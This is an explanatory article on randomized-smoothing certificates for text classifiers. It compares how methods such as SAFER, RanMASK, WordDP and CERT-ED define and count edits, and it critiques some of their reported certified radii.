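# What a certified radius counted in edited words means for text

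## What does a smoothing certificate promise about a text?

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam" or a set of four news topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small changes to a text can change the label they give. Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose label provably stays the same when the input changes by a limited amount. Researchers developed it for images and soon applied it to text, where it is much less obvious what "a limited amount" should mean.

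Take an invented news item of 40 words:

> Shares in the carmaker Norvik rose four percent on Tuesday after the company reported higher quarterly profits and said strong demand for its small electric vans would let it open a second factory near the port of Gdansk next spring.

It is about as long as the items in AG News, a collection that researchers often use to test classifiers on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The right label is business. Suppose someone replaces "company" with "firm" and "profits" with "earnings", and the classifier switches to science and technology. A human reader still sees the same business story. An edit made to change a classifier's answer is called an adversarial edit, and attackers find such edits by automated search. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to judge film reviews. A synonym-swapping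 attack cut its accuracy from 91 percent to 20.1 percent.

Defenders test many defences against such attacks by running the known attacks and counting how many fail. A stronger attack may still succeed, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that later attacks broke many defences tested this way. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that covers every altered text in a defined set, including those nobody has tried.

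### From random copies to a radius

Smoothing adds a voting procedure to an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The procedure first makes many randomly altered copies of the text. For images, Cohen and colleagues add random noise to every pixel; for text, the procedure usually hides, deletes or swaps random words. Suppose each copy of the 40-word Norvik item hides 36 words and leaves 4 visible. One copy might show only "carmaker", "reported", "vans" and "port", and another only "the", "rose", "quarterly" and "would".

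The base classifier then labels each copy. Developers usually train it on such damaged texts, because otherwise it would classify copies with only four words left poorly. A label's vote share is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share.

There are usually too many possible copies to compute a vote share exactly. A 40-word text has 91,390 ways to keep 4 words and nearly 138 billion ways to keep 20. The procedure therefore draws a sample, as in an opinion poll. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, draw 1,000 copies to pick the leading label and then 5,000 more to estimate its share. They use a cautious lower bound on that share rather than the raw percentage. If 4,300 of the 5,000 copies of the Norvik item were classified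 as business, the raw share would be 86 percent, and the lower bound would be about 85 percent with 95 percent confidence.

This bound also gives a guarantee about altered versions of the text. If an attacker changes one word, the change is visible in only one copy out of ten, because each copy shows 4 of the 40 words. In the other copies the changed word is hidden, so the original and altered texts give identical copies and the base classifier gives identical votes. One changed word can therefore move a vote share by at most 10 percentage points, and three can move it by at most 30, which leaves business with at least 55 percent. Four could bring it down to 45 percent and flip the majority, so the certified radius of this text is three words. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, worked out this argument for images with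 hidden pixels, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to words. The exact formulas count the overlaps between changed words more precisely.

The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works. It allows for the worst case, in which the classifier gives every copy that shows a changed word a label other than the original. Cohen and colleagues stress that their theorem for images also holds for any base classifier, which is why smoothing works with very large models. Because it assumes the worst case, the certificate is conservative. A real attacker may well need more than three changes to flip the label of the Norvik item, and a text that the method fails to certify is not necessarily vulnerable.

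*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) disputes how far this generality reaches. It studies mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each piece of the text through a few of many sub-networks. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it reports that standard attacks broke more than 30 percent of the certificates that existing smoothing methods had issued for such models. It argues that an edit can reroute the text and so change the function that the certificate is about. This is hard to reconcile with the argument above, which requires only that the model be a single function from text to label, as a model with a router still is. If certificates fail that often, the cause is more probably how a particular method computes its bound, or that the testers judged attacks by a vote over too few copies.

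The random changes can also be of a different kind from the attacker's. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) only deletes words to make its copies, yet its certificate also covers inserted and substituted words. The proof requires that the original and the altered text often produce the same copy. Deletion achieves this even when the texts differ in length, because it can cut both down to the words they share.

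### The three parts of a certificate

Write *x* for the original text, *g* for the smoothed classifier and *r* for the certified radius. A certificate then has the form

*g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*) for every text *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most *r*.

The texts *x′* that meet the condition make up the certified region. What this region means in practice depends largely on how "distance" is defined. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) specifies which operations the attacker may perform (deleting, inserting, substituting), how to divide the text into the pieces that one operation acts on, and how many operations the certificate covers.

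A reported radius gives the number of edits but not the kind. A radius of three could mean three words swapped for synonyms from a fixed list, three words replaced by anything, or any mix of three insertions and deletions. A large radius can cover only a narrow range of edits. Ye and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who may change every word of the text at once, but only to listed synonyms. Zeng and colleagues let the attacker replace a word with anything, and their certificates cover a handful of words.

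The defender seldom has the original text. A spam filter receives a message that someone may already have altered, and it computes the certificate around that message. This works because the distance between two texts is usually the same in either direction. If the attacker made two edits and the received message has a certified radius of three, the unaltered message lies inside the certified region and has the same label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that when the allowed edits are one-sided, the defender has to reverse them. If an attacker can only insert words, for example, the certificate must cover deletions from the received text.

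### Why images have a customary distance and text does not

An image of a given size is a fixed grid of numbers, so one can compare two images by subtracting them pixel by pixel and combining the differences into a single number. Cohen and colleagues use the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. On their scale, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Levine and Feizi instead count the changed pixels. But most work on images uses one of two or three standard distances, and radii in the same distance on the same image collection are directly comparable. The straight-line distance also suits Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues prove that with this noise, one can certify from the vote shares alone exactly the images within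 a certain straight-line distance.

Text has no such default distance. Subtracting "profits" from "earnings" has no meaning, and no word lies a tenth of the way between them. Texts also differ in length, and an attacker can change the length. *AdaptDel* (Huang and colleagues) calls the usual image distances fundamentally incompatible with such data. Each text method therefore has to define which edits it covers and how to count them.

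### Words, tokens and characters

The radius can be counted in words, characters or subword tokens. In most of this literature, a word is whatever stands between two spaces. A character is a single letter, digit or sign. A subword token falls between the two and is the unit in which most language models read text. Common words form one token each, while rare or misspelt words break into several.

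Suppose an attacker changes "profits" to "pr0f1ts" in the Norvik item. This is one word edit or two character edits ("o" to "0" and "i" to "1"). A subword tokenizer that has "profits" as a single token might split the misspelling into "pr", "0", "f", "1" and "ts", which makes five token edits (one substitution and four insertions). A certificate for two edits would cover this change if edits were counted in words or characters, but not if they were counted in these tokens. The unit used to count edits need not be the unit the model reads. *CERT-ED* (Huang et al.) counts edits in whole words, although its base classifier works on subword tokens.

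### Hamming distance and edit distance

Two ways of counting dominate. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they have different words. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Take the five words "shares rose four percent Tuesday" as the starting point:

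| Altered text | Hamming distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| shares rose six percent Monday | 2 | 2 |
| Norvik shares rose four percent | 5 | 2 |
| Norvik shares rose four percent Tuesday | undefined | 1 |

The first row has two substitutions, and the distances agree. In the second row, the attacker has added a word at the front and dropped the last one. This shifts every remaining word by one place, so all five positions differ even though the attacker made only two edits. The third row has six words instead of five, so the Hamming distance does not apply to it. The difference between the distances matters for security because, as *CERT-ED* stresses, a single inserted word takes a text outside every certificate that covers only substitutions, however large its radius.

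### From one text to a test set

A certificate applies to only one text, so to rate a classifier, researchers certify every text in a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated *r*. For methods without a graded radius, such as that of Ye and colleagues, researchers report the share of texts that are labeled correctly and certified against the whole set of permitted edits.

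Zargarbashi and colleagues give both this figure and the share of texts with a certified label, right or wrong. They used AG News and an edit-distance certificate:

| Radius | Label certified | Label certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 14.5% |

A certificate proves only that the label is stable. At radius 1, the columns differ by 4.6 points, which means that for about one text in twenty, the classifier gave a wrong answer that provably no single edit could change. The label of an altered text is correct only if the original label was correct and the edits did not change the right answer.

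Many papers reduce such a table to one number, the median certified radius. It is the largest radius that at least half of the test texts reach, with misclassified texts counted as failures. Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with five texts whose results are {N/A, N/A, 1, 2, 3}, where N/A marks a wrong label. The median is 1, because three of the five texts reach radius 1 and only two reach radius 2. Leaving out the two failures would raise the median to 2 and make the classifier look more robust than it is. In the AG News table the median is 3, because 60.3 percent of texts reach that radius and 38.2 percent reach the next. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) cautions that the median shows only a small slice of the curve. For example, the results {N/A, N/A, 1, 1, 1} and {N/A, N/A, 1, 9, 9} have the same median.

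### What the confidence level covers

Certificates from smoothing come with a confidence level, which is 95 percent in the text experiments of both Zeng and colleagues and *CERT-ED*, and 99.9 percent in the image experiments of Cohen and colleagues. The uncertainty comes only from sampling. The random copies may by chance include so many that favour the leading label that the lower bound on the vote share comes out too high. At 95 percent confidence, this happens in at most 5 percent of certification runs. In the other runs, the certificate holds for every text in the certified region, so the 5 percent is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Over 1,000 test texts, one should expect at most 50 faulty certificates at this level and at most one at 99.9 percent.

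Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a certificate that takes less computation. Its "5 percent" instead limits an average over future inputs, so that at most 5 percent of them may be certified even though an edit has flipped their label. The rate can be higher for some groups of texts.

As Levine and Feizi point out, the certificate concerns the true vote share of the altered text, but a deployed classifier only estimates that share from a sample of copies. Cohen and colleagues handle this by letting the classifier abstain when the sampled vote is too close to call. An attacker can exploit this rule with edits just inside the certified radius, which leave the original label barely above half of the vote. The original label still has the true majority, so the certificate holds, but the system may often abstain.

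## What does a certificate over a fixed synonym list cover?

SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, certifies a text against synonym swaps. Each word in the vocabulary has a synonym set, which contains the word itself and the words an attacker may replace it with. The attacker may change up to *R* words of the text, each to a member of its own synonym set.

Ye and colleagues set *R* to the length of the text in their experiments, so any number of words may be swapped. A text is then either certified against every combination of listed swaps or not certified at all, so the paper reports certified accuracy and no radius. Suppose that in the Norvik item "company" has two listed substitutes, "profits" three and "rose" one, and no other word has any. The certified region then contains 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 texts, including the original. The number grows quickly with length. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial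 Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counts a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per film review with a similar list. The certificate for the Norvik item does not cover replacing "company" with "charity", because "charity" is not a listed substitute.

### How the list is made

The list comes from GloVe, a published collection that represents each word by a vector, a row of numbers learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their raw vectors are often close. A correction called counter-fitting uses known word pairs to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) explains that perfect synonyms should then have a cosine of 1 and perfect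 antonyms a cosine of 0. Ye and colleagues apply this and one further correction, then list two words as synonyms if their cosine is at least 0.8.

A cosine threshold makes synonym sets symmetric, so if "earnings" is in the set of "profits", then "profits" is in the set of "earnings". The defender needs this symmetry because the text they receive may already be altered. Jia and colleagues instead start from each word's eight nearest neighbours, which need not be mutual. A rare word may have "profits" among its eight nearest neighbours even though eight other words are nearer to "profits" than it is.

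### From overlapping sets to a certificate

SAFER also makes its random copies by swapping words, but it draws the replacements from a larger set, the perturbation set. To build it, Ye and colleagues link all pairs of listed synonyms and group all the words connected by a chain of links. For example, "profits" might link to "gains", "gains" to "increases", and "increases" to "rises", which would put all four words in one group. If a group has at most 100 words, it is the perturbation set of each of its members. In a larger group, a word's perturbation set is the 100 members most similar to it. To make a copy, SAFER replaces every word of the text with a random member of that word's perturbation set, which may be the word itself.

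Suppose the perturbation sets of "profits" and "earnings" have 100 words each and share 97 of them. Then 97 percent of the draws for "profits" could equally have come from "earnings", and with the same probability, because the sets are the same size. Write *P*ₓ for the perturbation set of a word *x*. Its overlap *q*ₓ is the worst case over its listed synonyms *x′*:

*q*ₓ = the smallest value of |*P*ₓ ∩ *P*ₓ′| / |*P*ₓ|.

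SAFER draws the words of a copy independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker changes *R* words, the worst choice is the *R* words with the lowest overlaps, *q*₁ to *q*_R. The share of copies that the original text can produce and the altered text cannot is then at most

*q*_X = 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_R.

The defender wants a high *q*ₓ and a low *q*_X. As with masking, votes can differ only on copies that the two texts do not share, so the leading label may lose up to *q*_X of the vote and the runner-up may gain as much. The certificate therefore requires the gap between their vote shares to exceed 2*q*_X. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound using only the two vote shares, because some base classifier with the same shares would reach it.

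With an overlap of 0.97 for every changed word, the requirement rises as follows:

| Words changed | *q*_X | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Vote shares add up to 1, so no text can meet the condition in the last row.

Suppose 20 words of the Norvik item have listed synonyms with an overlap of 0.97, and the other 20 have none. If 98 percent of the copies are classified as business and 1 percent as science and technology, the gap is 0.97 and the item passes. If the shares are 90 and 6 percent, the gap is 0.84 and the item fails. The same formula would certify the item against any 17 listed swaps, but SAFER sets *R* to the full length and so counts the item as a failure.

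These figures assume exact vote shares. Ye and colleagues estimate the shares from 5,000 copies and require a safety margin, which is about 0.05 for four labels at their 1 percent significance level. So the estimated gap for 20 swaps would have to exceed 0.96.

### Swaps that cost nothing

If "company", "firm" and "corporation" form a closed group, with no listed synonyms outside it, all three have the same perturbation set. A random copy then contains each with probability one third, whichever one the original text contained. The overlap is exactly 1, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. The same holds for every closed group of up to 100 words. If all the changeable words of a text belong to such groups, *q*_X is 0 and any lead larger than the sampling margin is enough to certify the text.

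A long text can be certified only if most of its words have an overlap of 1 or have no synonyms. The gap can't exceed 1, so the product of the overlaps has to stay above one half. An overlap below 1 occurs only between perturbation sets of 100 words, so it is at most 0.99, and 69 such factors bring the product below one half. A certified text of any length can therefore contain at most 68 words with an overlap below 1. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an average length of 215 words for reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In a certified review of that length, at least 147 words have an overlap of 1 or no synonyms.

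For these words the certificate is true by construction, because the smoothed classifier can't tell the members of a group apart. It also loses whatever the difference between them would have told it. Jia and colleagues considered merging all linked words in their own list and found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would fall into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER's cap of 100 words prevents a merger on that scale. Ye and colleagues tested other caps on IMDB with a small convolutional network (CNN), a simpler model than BERT:

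| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the certificate fails on fewer of the texts that the classifier gets right. But the copies also drift further from the original meaning, and with sets of more than 100 words the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that SAFER's chains connect many unrelated words. In their tests, gaining robustness lowered SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts from 96 to 82 percent.

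### Other methods with the same kind of limit

Two earlier methods certify synonym swaps without random copies. Jia and colleagues use a technique called interval bound propagation. They represent each word by its vector and take the smallest box containing the vectors of all its permitted substitutes. They then compute, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce from anything in these boxes. If the right label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of swaps can change the answer. The technique needs no sampling, so its certificates have no confidence level. However, the ranges widen with every layer, and they became too loose to use when Zhao and colleagues tried the technique on BERT.

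Jia and colleagues let every word change, as SAFER does. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the number of swaps. They took synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original word. They trained their models for three swaps and tested them with one to six. On their film-review sentences, three swaps allow at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, few enough to check one by one. Checking them all exposed errors that a standard attack had missed. For example, one model's prediction for a sentence changed from positive to negative when "provides" became "gives".

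Both papers certify "synonym substitutions", but the certified region contains a median of 10³¹ texts in one paper and at most a few thousand in the other. Part of the difference comes from the number of swaps, and the rest comes from the synonym list and the length of the texts.

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, which also certifies a text against up to a stated number of swaps, *L*, each within the word's synonym set. The paper reports results for limits such as 20 and 40. The proof comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any single record, and treats the text as the database and each word as a record. A parameter ε limits the effect of the permitted swaps, which can change a label's average score by a factor of at most e^ε. The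 leading label's score could fall by this factor while the runner-up's rises by it, so the leading score must be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. That is 2.7 times at ε = 0.5 and about 20 times at ε = 1.5, and WordDP certified almost no IMDB reviews when ε was around 1.5.

*L* does not appear in this condition. It sets how many words the method may swap when it makes its own copies, so changing *L* also changes the smoothed classifier. With an ordinary radius, certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. In WordDP's main results on AG News, however, a larger *L* mostly gave a higher certified accuracy. The figures for 20 and 40 words therefore can't be read as one classifier's accuracy at two radii.

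The proof may also have a gap, because it assumes that copies of the original and altered texts come from the same pool. This is true when *L* covers every changeable word, since WordDP assumes that all members of a synonym set have the same synonyms. But in a long review with *L* = 20, the pools differ, because a copy 20 swaps away from the original may be 40 swaps away from the altered text. The guarantee therefore seems to need a further argument when *L* is smaller than the number of changeable words.

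### The list changes the score

SAFER's results on IMDB and Amazon reviews were the best of their kind in 2020. Ye and colleagues compared it with the two interval methods, using their own synonym list for all three. On 1,250 IMDB reviews, SAFER with a CNN certified 81.16 percent, against 79.74 percent for the method of Jia and colleagues and 78.74 percent for that of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. SAFER's lead over the better interval method was about 18 reviews. It gained more from being able to use BERT, which raised its result to 87.35 percent. On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels instead of two, SAFER certified 24.92 percent and the interval methods 14.00 and 12.36 percent.

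Two years later, Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER with the list of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated. They also dropped a filter that Jia and colleagues had used in testing, which rules out swaps that a language model finds too unlikely in the sentence. The certified accuracies on IMDB vary with these choices:

| Permitted swaps | Interval method of Jia and colleagues (CNN) | SAFER (BERT) |
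|---|---|---|
| List of Ye and colleagues | 79.74% | 87.35% |
| List of Jia and colleagues, with filter | 74.2% | not reported |
| List of Jia and colleagues, no filter | 68.60% | 69.20% |

SAFER drops by 18 points from the first row to the last, and its lead over the interval method nearly disappears. The synonym list is probably the main cause, although the rows come from different papers, and Zhao and colleagues used a stricter confidence level of 99.9 percent. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, the interval method is ahead, with 83.81 percent to SAFER's 80.63 percent.

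Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS, reached 76.45 percent on IMDB and 90.58 percent on Yelp. It turns the text into a vector and adds Gaussian noise to the vector, as smoothing does for images. This gives a radius in the vector space, but CISS uses the radius only to check whether all listed swaps stay inside it, so the certificate again covers only those swaps.

### One word outside the list

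All these certificates assume that the attacker uses only synonyms on the defender's list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this unrealistic because nobody can dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack considers up to 50 substitutes per word and accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.7. Other attacks use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, or misspell existing words.

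Suppose "proceeds" has a cosine of 0.75 with "profits", which passes TextFooler's threshold but not SAFER's. An attacker who changes "profits" to "proceeds" in the Norvik item has made only one edit, but the item is outside the certified region, even if the certificate covered every combination of listed swaps in all 40 words. If the perturbation sets of the two words don't overlap at all, the overlap term is 0, so the whole product is 0 and *q*_X is 1. The original and the altered text then have no random copies in common, so we can't infer anything about the vote on one from the vote on the other.

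The same caution applies to Ye and colleagues' conclusion that SAFER would keep at least its certified 87.35 percent accuracy against TextFooler, the attack that broke their undefended BERT. This follows only if TextFooler draws its substitutes from SAFER's list, which its usual settings do not require.

A text without a guarantee may still get the right label. Zhao and colleagues tested SAFER against attacks that combined listed swaps with edits outside the list. Its accuracy on Yelp fell from 80.63 percent to 67.1 percent when the attack also rephrased sentences, and to 69.0 percent when the attack also repeated and deleted words. On IMDB, accuracy fell by only about three points, from 69.20 percent to 66.4 and 66.2 percent respectively.

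Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "out-of-vocabulary" token to every synonym set to stand for any string the model has no vector for. A misspelling such as "pr0fits" would then be a listed swap, but "proceeds" would not, because it is an ordinary word with its own vector. The added token also conflicts with letting every word change, because an attacker could turn the whole text into unknown tokens, and no useful classifier can keep its label on a text with no readable words. The certificate would again have to limit the number of changed words, as in the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, where the attacker can write anything in a few positions.

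## What does "any five words may change" promise?

RanMASK, the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, limits only how many words change. In the Norvik item, replacing "profits" with "earnings", "goals" or the misspelling "pr0f1ts" counts as one change. A certified radius of five covers all 658,008 ways to pick five of the item's 40 words, whatever the attacker writes in those places.

Many of the texts the certificate covers are gibberish, and some mean the opposite of the original. In the journal version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues add the condition that an altered text must stay close to the original in meaning. The proof in the first version works without this condition, so the certificate holds for the gibberish too.

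### How many copies show a changed word

RanMASK replaces each word it hides with a mask symbol. Models such as BERT learn language by guessing masked words, so they can often classify a heavily masked text. At a masking rate of 90 percent, each copy of the Norvik item shows 4 of its 40 words.

The rough estimate of 10 percentage points per changed word is slightly too high, because it counts a copy twice if the copy shows two changed words. The exact calculation starts with the chance that a copy hides one changed word, which is 36/40. Such a copy also hides 35 of the other 39 words, so it hides a second changed word with probability 35/39, a third with probability 34/38, and so on.

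Write *h* for the number of words in the text, *k* for the number that each copy shows and *d* for the number of changed words. *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The product of the *d* fractions is then *C*(*h* − *d*, *k*) / *C*(*h*, *k*), and the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − *C*(*h* − *d*, *k*) / *C*(*h*, *k*).

In the worst case, the leading label loses all of these copies. If its vote share minus Δ is still above one half, no change of *d* words can alter the majority. For *h* = 40 and *k* = 4 this gives:

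| Words changed | Copies that show a changed word (Δ) | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 55.2% | 105.2% |

The Norvik item's lower bound of about 85 percent is just short of what four changes require, so its radius stays at three. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six changes, because with seven, more than half of the copies contain at least one changed word, and the proof has to assume that the attacker wins all of those copies.

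The masking rate also has to be above 50 percent. A single changed word appears in *k*/*h* of the copies, and if that is half or more, no vote can certify even one change. Very short texts can fail for the same reason, since a copy of a two-word text has to show at least one word, which is half the text.

Zeng and colleagues motivate the method more optimistically. They argue that a copy will seldom show all the changed words at once, and that a few of them are often not enough to fool the base classifier. This is plausible, and a reason to expect that the smoothed classifier often withstands more changes than its radius. But the theorem doesn't use this argument, because it counts a copy as affected if even one changed word is visible.

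### The factor β

Levine and Feizi subtract the whole of Δ from the vote share. Zeng and colleagues subtract only a part of it, β × Δ. Their reason is that a label can only lose votes that it had. Take the copies of the original text that show at least one of the positions the attacker is going to change. β is the fraction of these copies to which the base classifier gives the leading label. If it gives them some other label anyway, the attacker gains nothing from them. The condition becomes

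vote share − β × Δ > 0.5.

This theorem is correct, but β depends on which positions the attacker picks, and the defender doesn't know them. Suppose the base classifier recognises the Norvik item as business by five words, "shares", "carmaker", "company", "quarterly" and "profits", and labels every copy that shows at least one of them business. If an attacker changes exactly these five words, β = 1. A 90 percent vote share for business can then drop by the full 42.7 points to 47.3 percent. If the other 10 percent of the original votes went to science and technology, that label can now reach 52.7 percent and win.

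Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over randomly drawn sets of positions. The average was so close to the vote share that they use the vote share in place of β in all their experiments. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and on AG News it stayed below 0.000025.

The average over all position sets of a given size equals the vote share, whatever the classifier does. All copies of a text show the same number of words, so each copy overlaps with the same number of these sets and has equal weight in the average. The measured difference is sampling noise, and it gives no information about the positions that an attacker would choose.

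The substitution can produce a false certificate, as an invented example shows. The headline is "Carmaker profits rise on strong van demand", and each copy shows one of its seven words. The base classifier answers "sports" when it sees "on" or "strong", and "business" for the other five, so the vote share of business is 5/7, or 0.714. Two changed words appear in two of the seven copies, so Δ is 0.286. With β set to the vote share, the condition gives 0.714 − 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.510, which certifies the headline against any two changes. But an attacker can change "carmaker" to "striker" and "profits" to "goals". If the base classifier answers "sports" for both new words, sports wins by four votes to three. All the vote shares are exact, so sampling error did not cause the false certificate.

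For the Norvik item with a vote share of 90 percent, substituting the vote share for β gives a radius of five, because 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.427 is 0.516, which is above 0.5. Setting β = 1, which is always valid, gives a radius of four. At this text length and masking rate, the two choices rarely differ by more than one word, but one word is a fifth to a quarter of the radius here.

The journal version keeps the substitution. In it, Zeng and colleagues write that β is "far less than 1 by its definition", and they present this as an advantage over earlier certificates. But with their own approximation, β is above one half for every text they can certify, and close to 1 for every text the classifier labels confidently. Only confidently labelled texts have large radii, so β offers less gain than the phrase suggests.

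### The reported medians

In the abstract of their journal article, Zeng and colleagues claim that more than half of the texts in AG News withstand any change of five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 withstand any change of two. The five and two words are median certified radii over 1,000 test texts. The base model was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

On AG News, masking 90 percent of the words gave a median certified radius of five words and an accuracy of 91.1 percent on unaltered texts. On SST-2, a median radius of two words required masking 70 or 80 percent of the words, which gave accuracies of 83.3 and 81.4 percent respectively, about ten points lower than with light masking. At 90 percent masking on SST-2, training failed and accuracy fell to 49.6 percent.

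One can check these medians against the formula for Δ. The third column of the following table gives the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify for a text of 40 words, which is about the average length in AG News:

| Masking rate | Words shown out of 40 | Largest possible radius | Reported median on AG News | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 0 | 1 | 96.2% |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
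| 60% | 16 | 1 | 2 | 95.7% |
| 70% | 12 | 1 | 2 | 94.5% |
| 75% | 10 | 2 | 3 | 93.9% |
| 80% | 8 | 3 | 3 | 92.0% |
| 85% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 5 | 91.1% |
| 95% | 2 | 11 | 5 | 85.8% |

In the first five rows, the reported median is one word higher than the largest possible radius. At 40 percent masking, for instance, a single changed word appears in 60 percent of the copies. An attacker who changes the predictions on those copies changes the outcome of the vote, so a radius of one is impossible. The choice of β can't explain the extra word, because β is 1 under either rule when the vote is unanimous.

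The likely cause is in the certification procedure as the paper prints it. The procedure tries *d* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the first *d* that fails the condition, when it should return the last one that passes. Every radius would then be one word too high. The corrected headline results would be four words for AG News and one for SST-2, still with the vote share in place of β.

A later experiment fits this reading. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News and obtained medians of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80, 90 and 95 percent, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. The two experiments differ in other ways, since Huang and colleagues certified the entire test set of 7,600 texts and estimated the radius from 4,000 copies instead of 5,000. They don't state which β they used, but β alone would not explain the gap at 80 percent masking, where a radius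 of three on a 40-word text requires a vote share above 99 percent under either rule. Four words is therefore the more credible median for AG News.

The excess matters most where the masking is light. Zeng and colleagues masked 30 percent of words in the classifiers they attacked on SST-2 and IMDB, and 15 percent on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A changed word appears in about 70 percent of the copies at 30 percent masking, and in about 85 percent at 15 percent masking. These classifiers may resist attacks well in practice, but they have no certificate against even a single changed word. The attack results and the certified radii describe the same classifier only for AG News, where the attacked classifier used 90 percent masking.

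### One inserted word

Suppose an attacker changes "rose four percent" in the Norvik item to "rose by four percent". The added word doesn't change the meaning, but the text now has 41 words, so no RanMASK radius covers it.

The proof would also fail, because the two texts would have no masked copies in common. A masked copy keeps one symbol for each hidden word, so every copy of the original has 40 positions and every copy of the altered text has 41. The base classifier could in principle label every 41-word input as sports, and we couldn't tell from the votes on the original.

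The attacker could restore the length by dropping another word, such as "small" in "small electric vans". The text then has 40 words again, but the words between the two edits have moved by one place, so 18 positions differ. The edit distance is 2 and the Hamming distance is 18, which is three times the largest radius that RanMASK can certify for this item at 90 percent masking.

An attacker can also insert a space. The misspelling "pr0fits" changes one word and stays inside the Hamming region, but "pro fits" splits one word into two and falls outside it. Both look like the same kind of typing error to a human reader.

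Attack programs do insert words. Huang and colleagues show an example in which one such program, Clare, inserted two words into a spam message, and an undefended classifier then mislabeled it. Their own method certifies this message for a radius of three edits, so the certificate covers the attack.

### Deleting words instead of masking them

This method deletes the hidden words and closes the gaps, so a copy no longer shows how long the text was. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) introduced it for classifiers with two labels and applied it to detecting malware. CERT-ED extends it to any number of labels and to ordinary text.

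The method deletes each word independently, with a probability equal to the deletion rate. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, a copy of the Norvik item keeps four words on average, and about 1.5 percent of copies are empty.

In 90 percent of the copies of the 41-word text, the inserted "by" is gone. These copies are random selections from the original 40 words, with the same probabilities as copies of the original text. Their votes therefore split in the same proportions as the votes on the original, and the inserted word can influence only the remaining 10 percent.

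For a general mix of edits, the proof takes the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If a copy of one text has lost every word outside this shared sequence, it could equally have come from the other text. A substitution leaves one unshared word in each text, an insertion leaves one in the altered text only, and a deletion leaves one in the original only.

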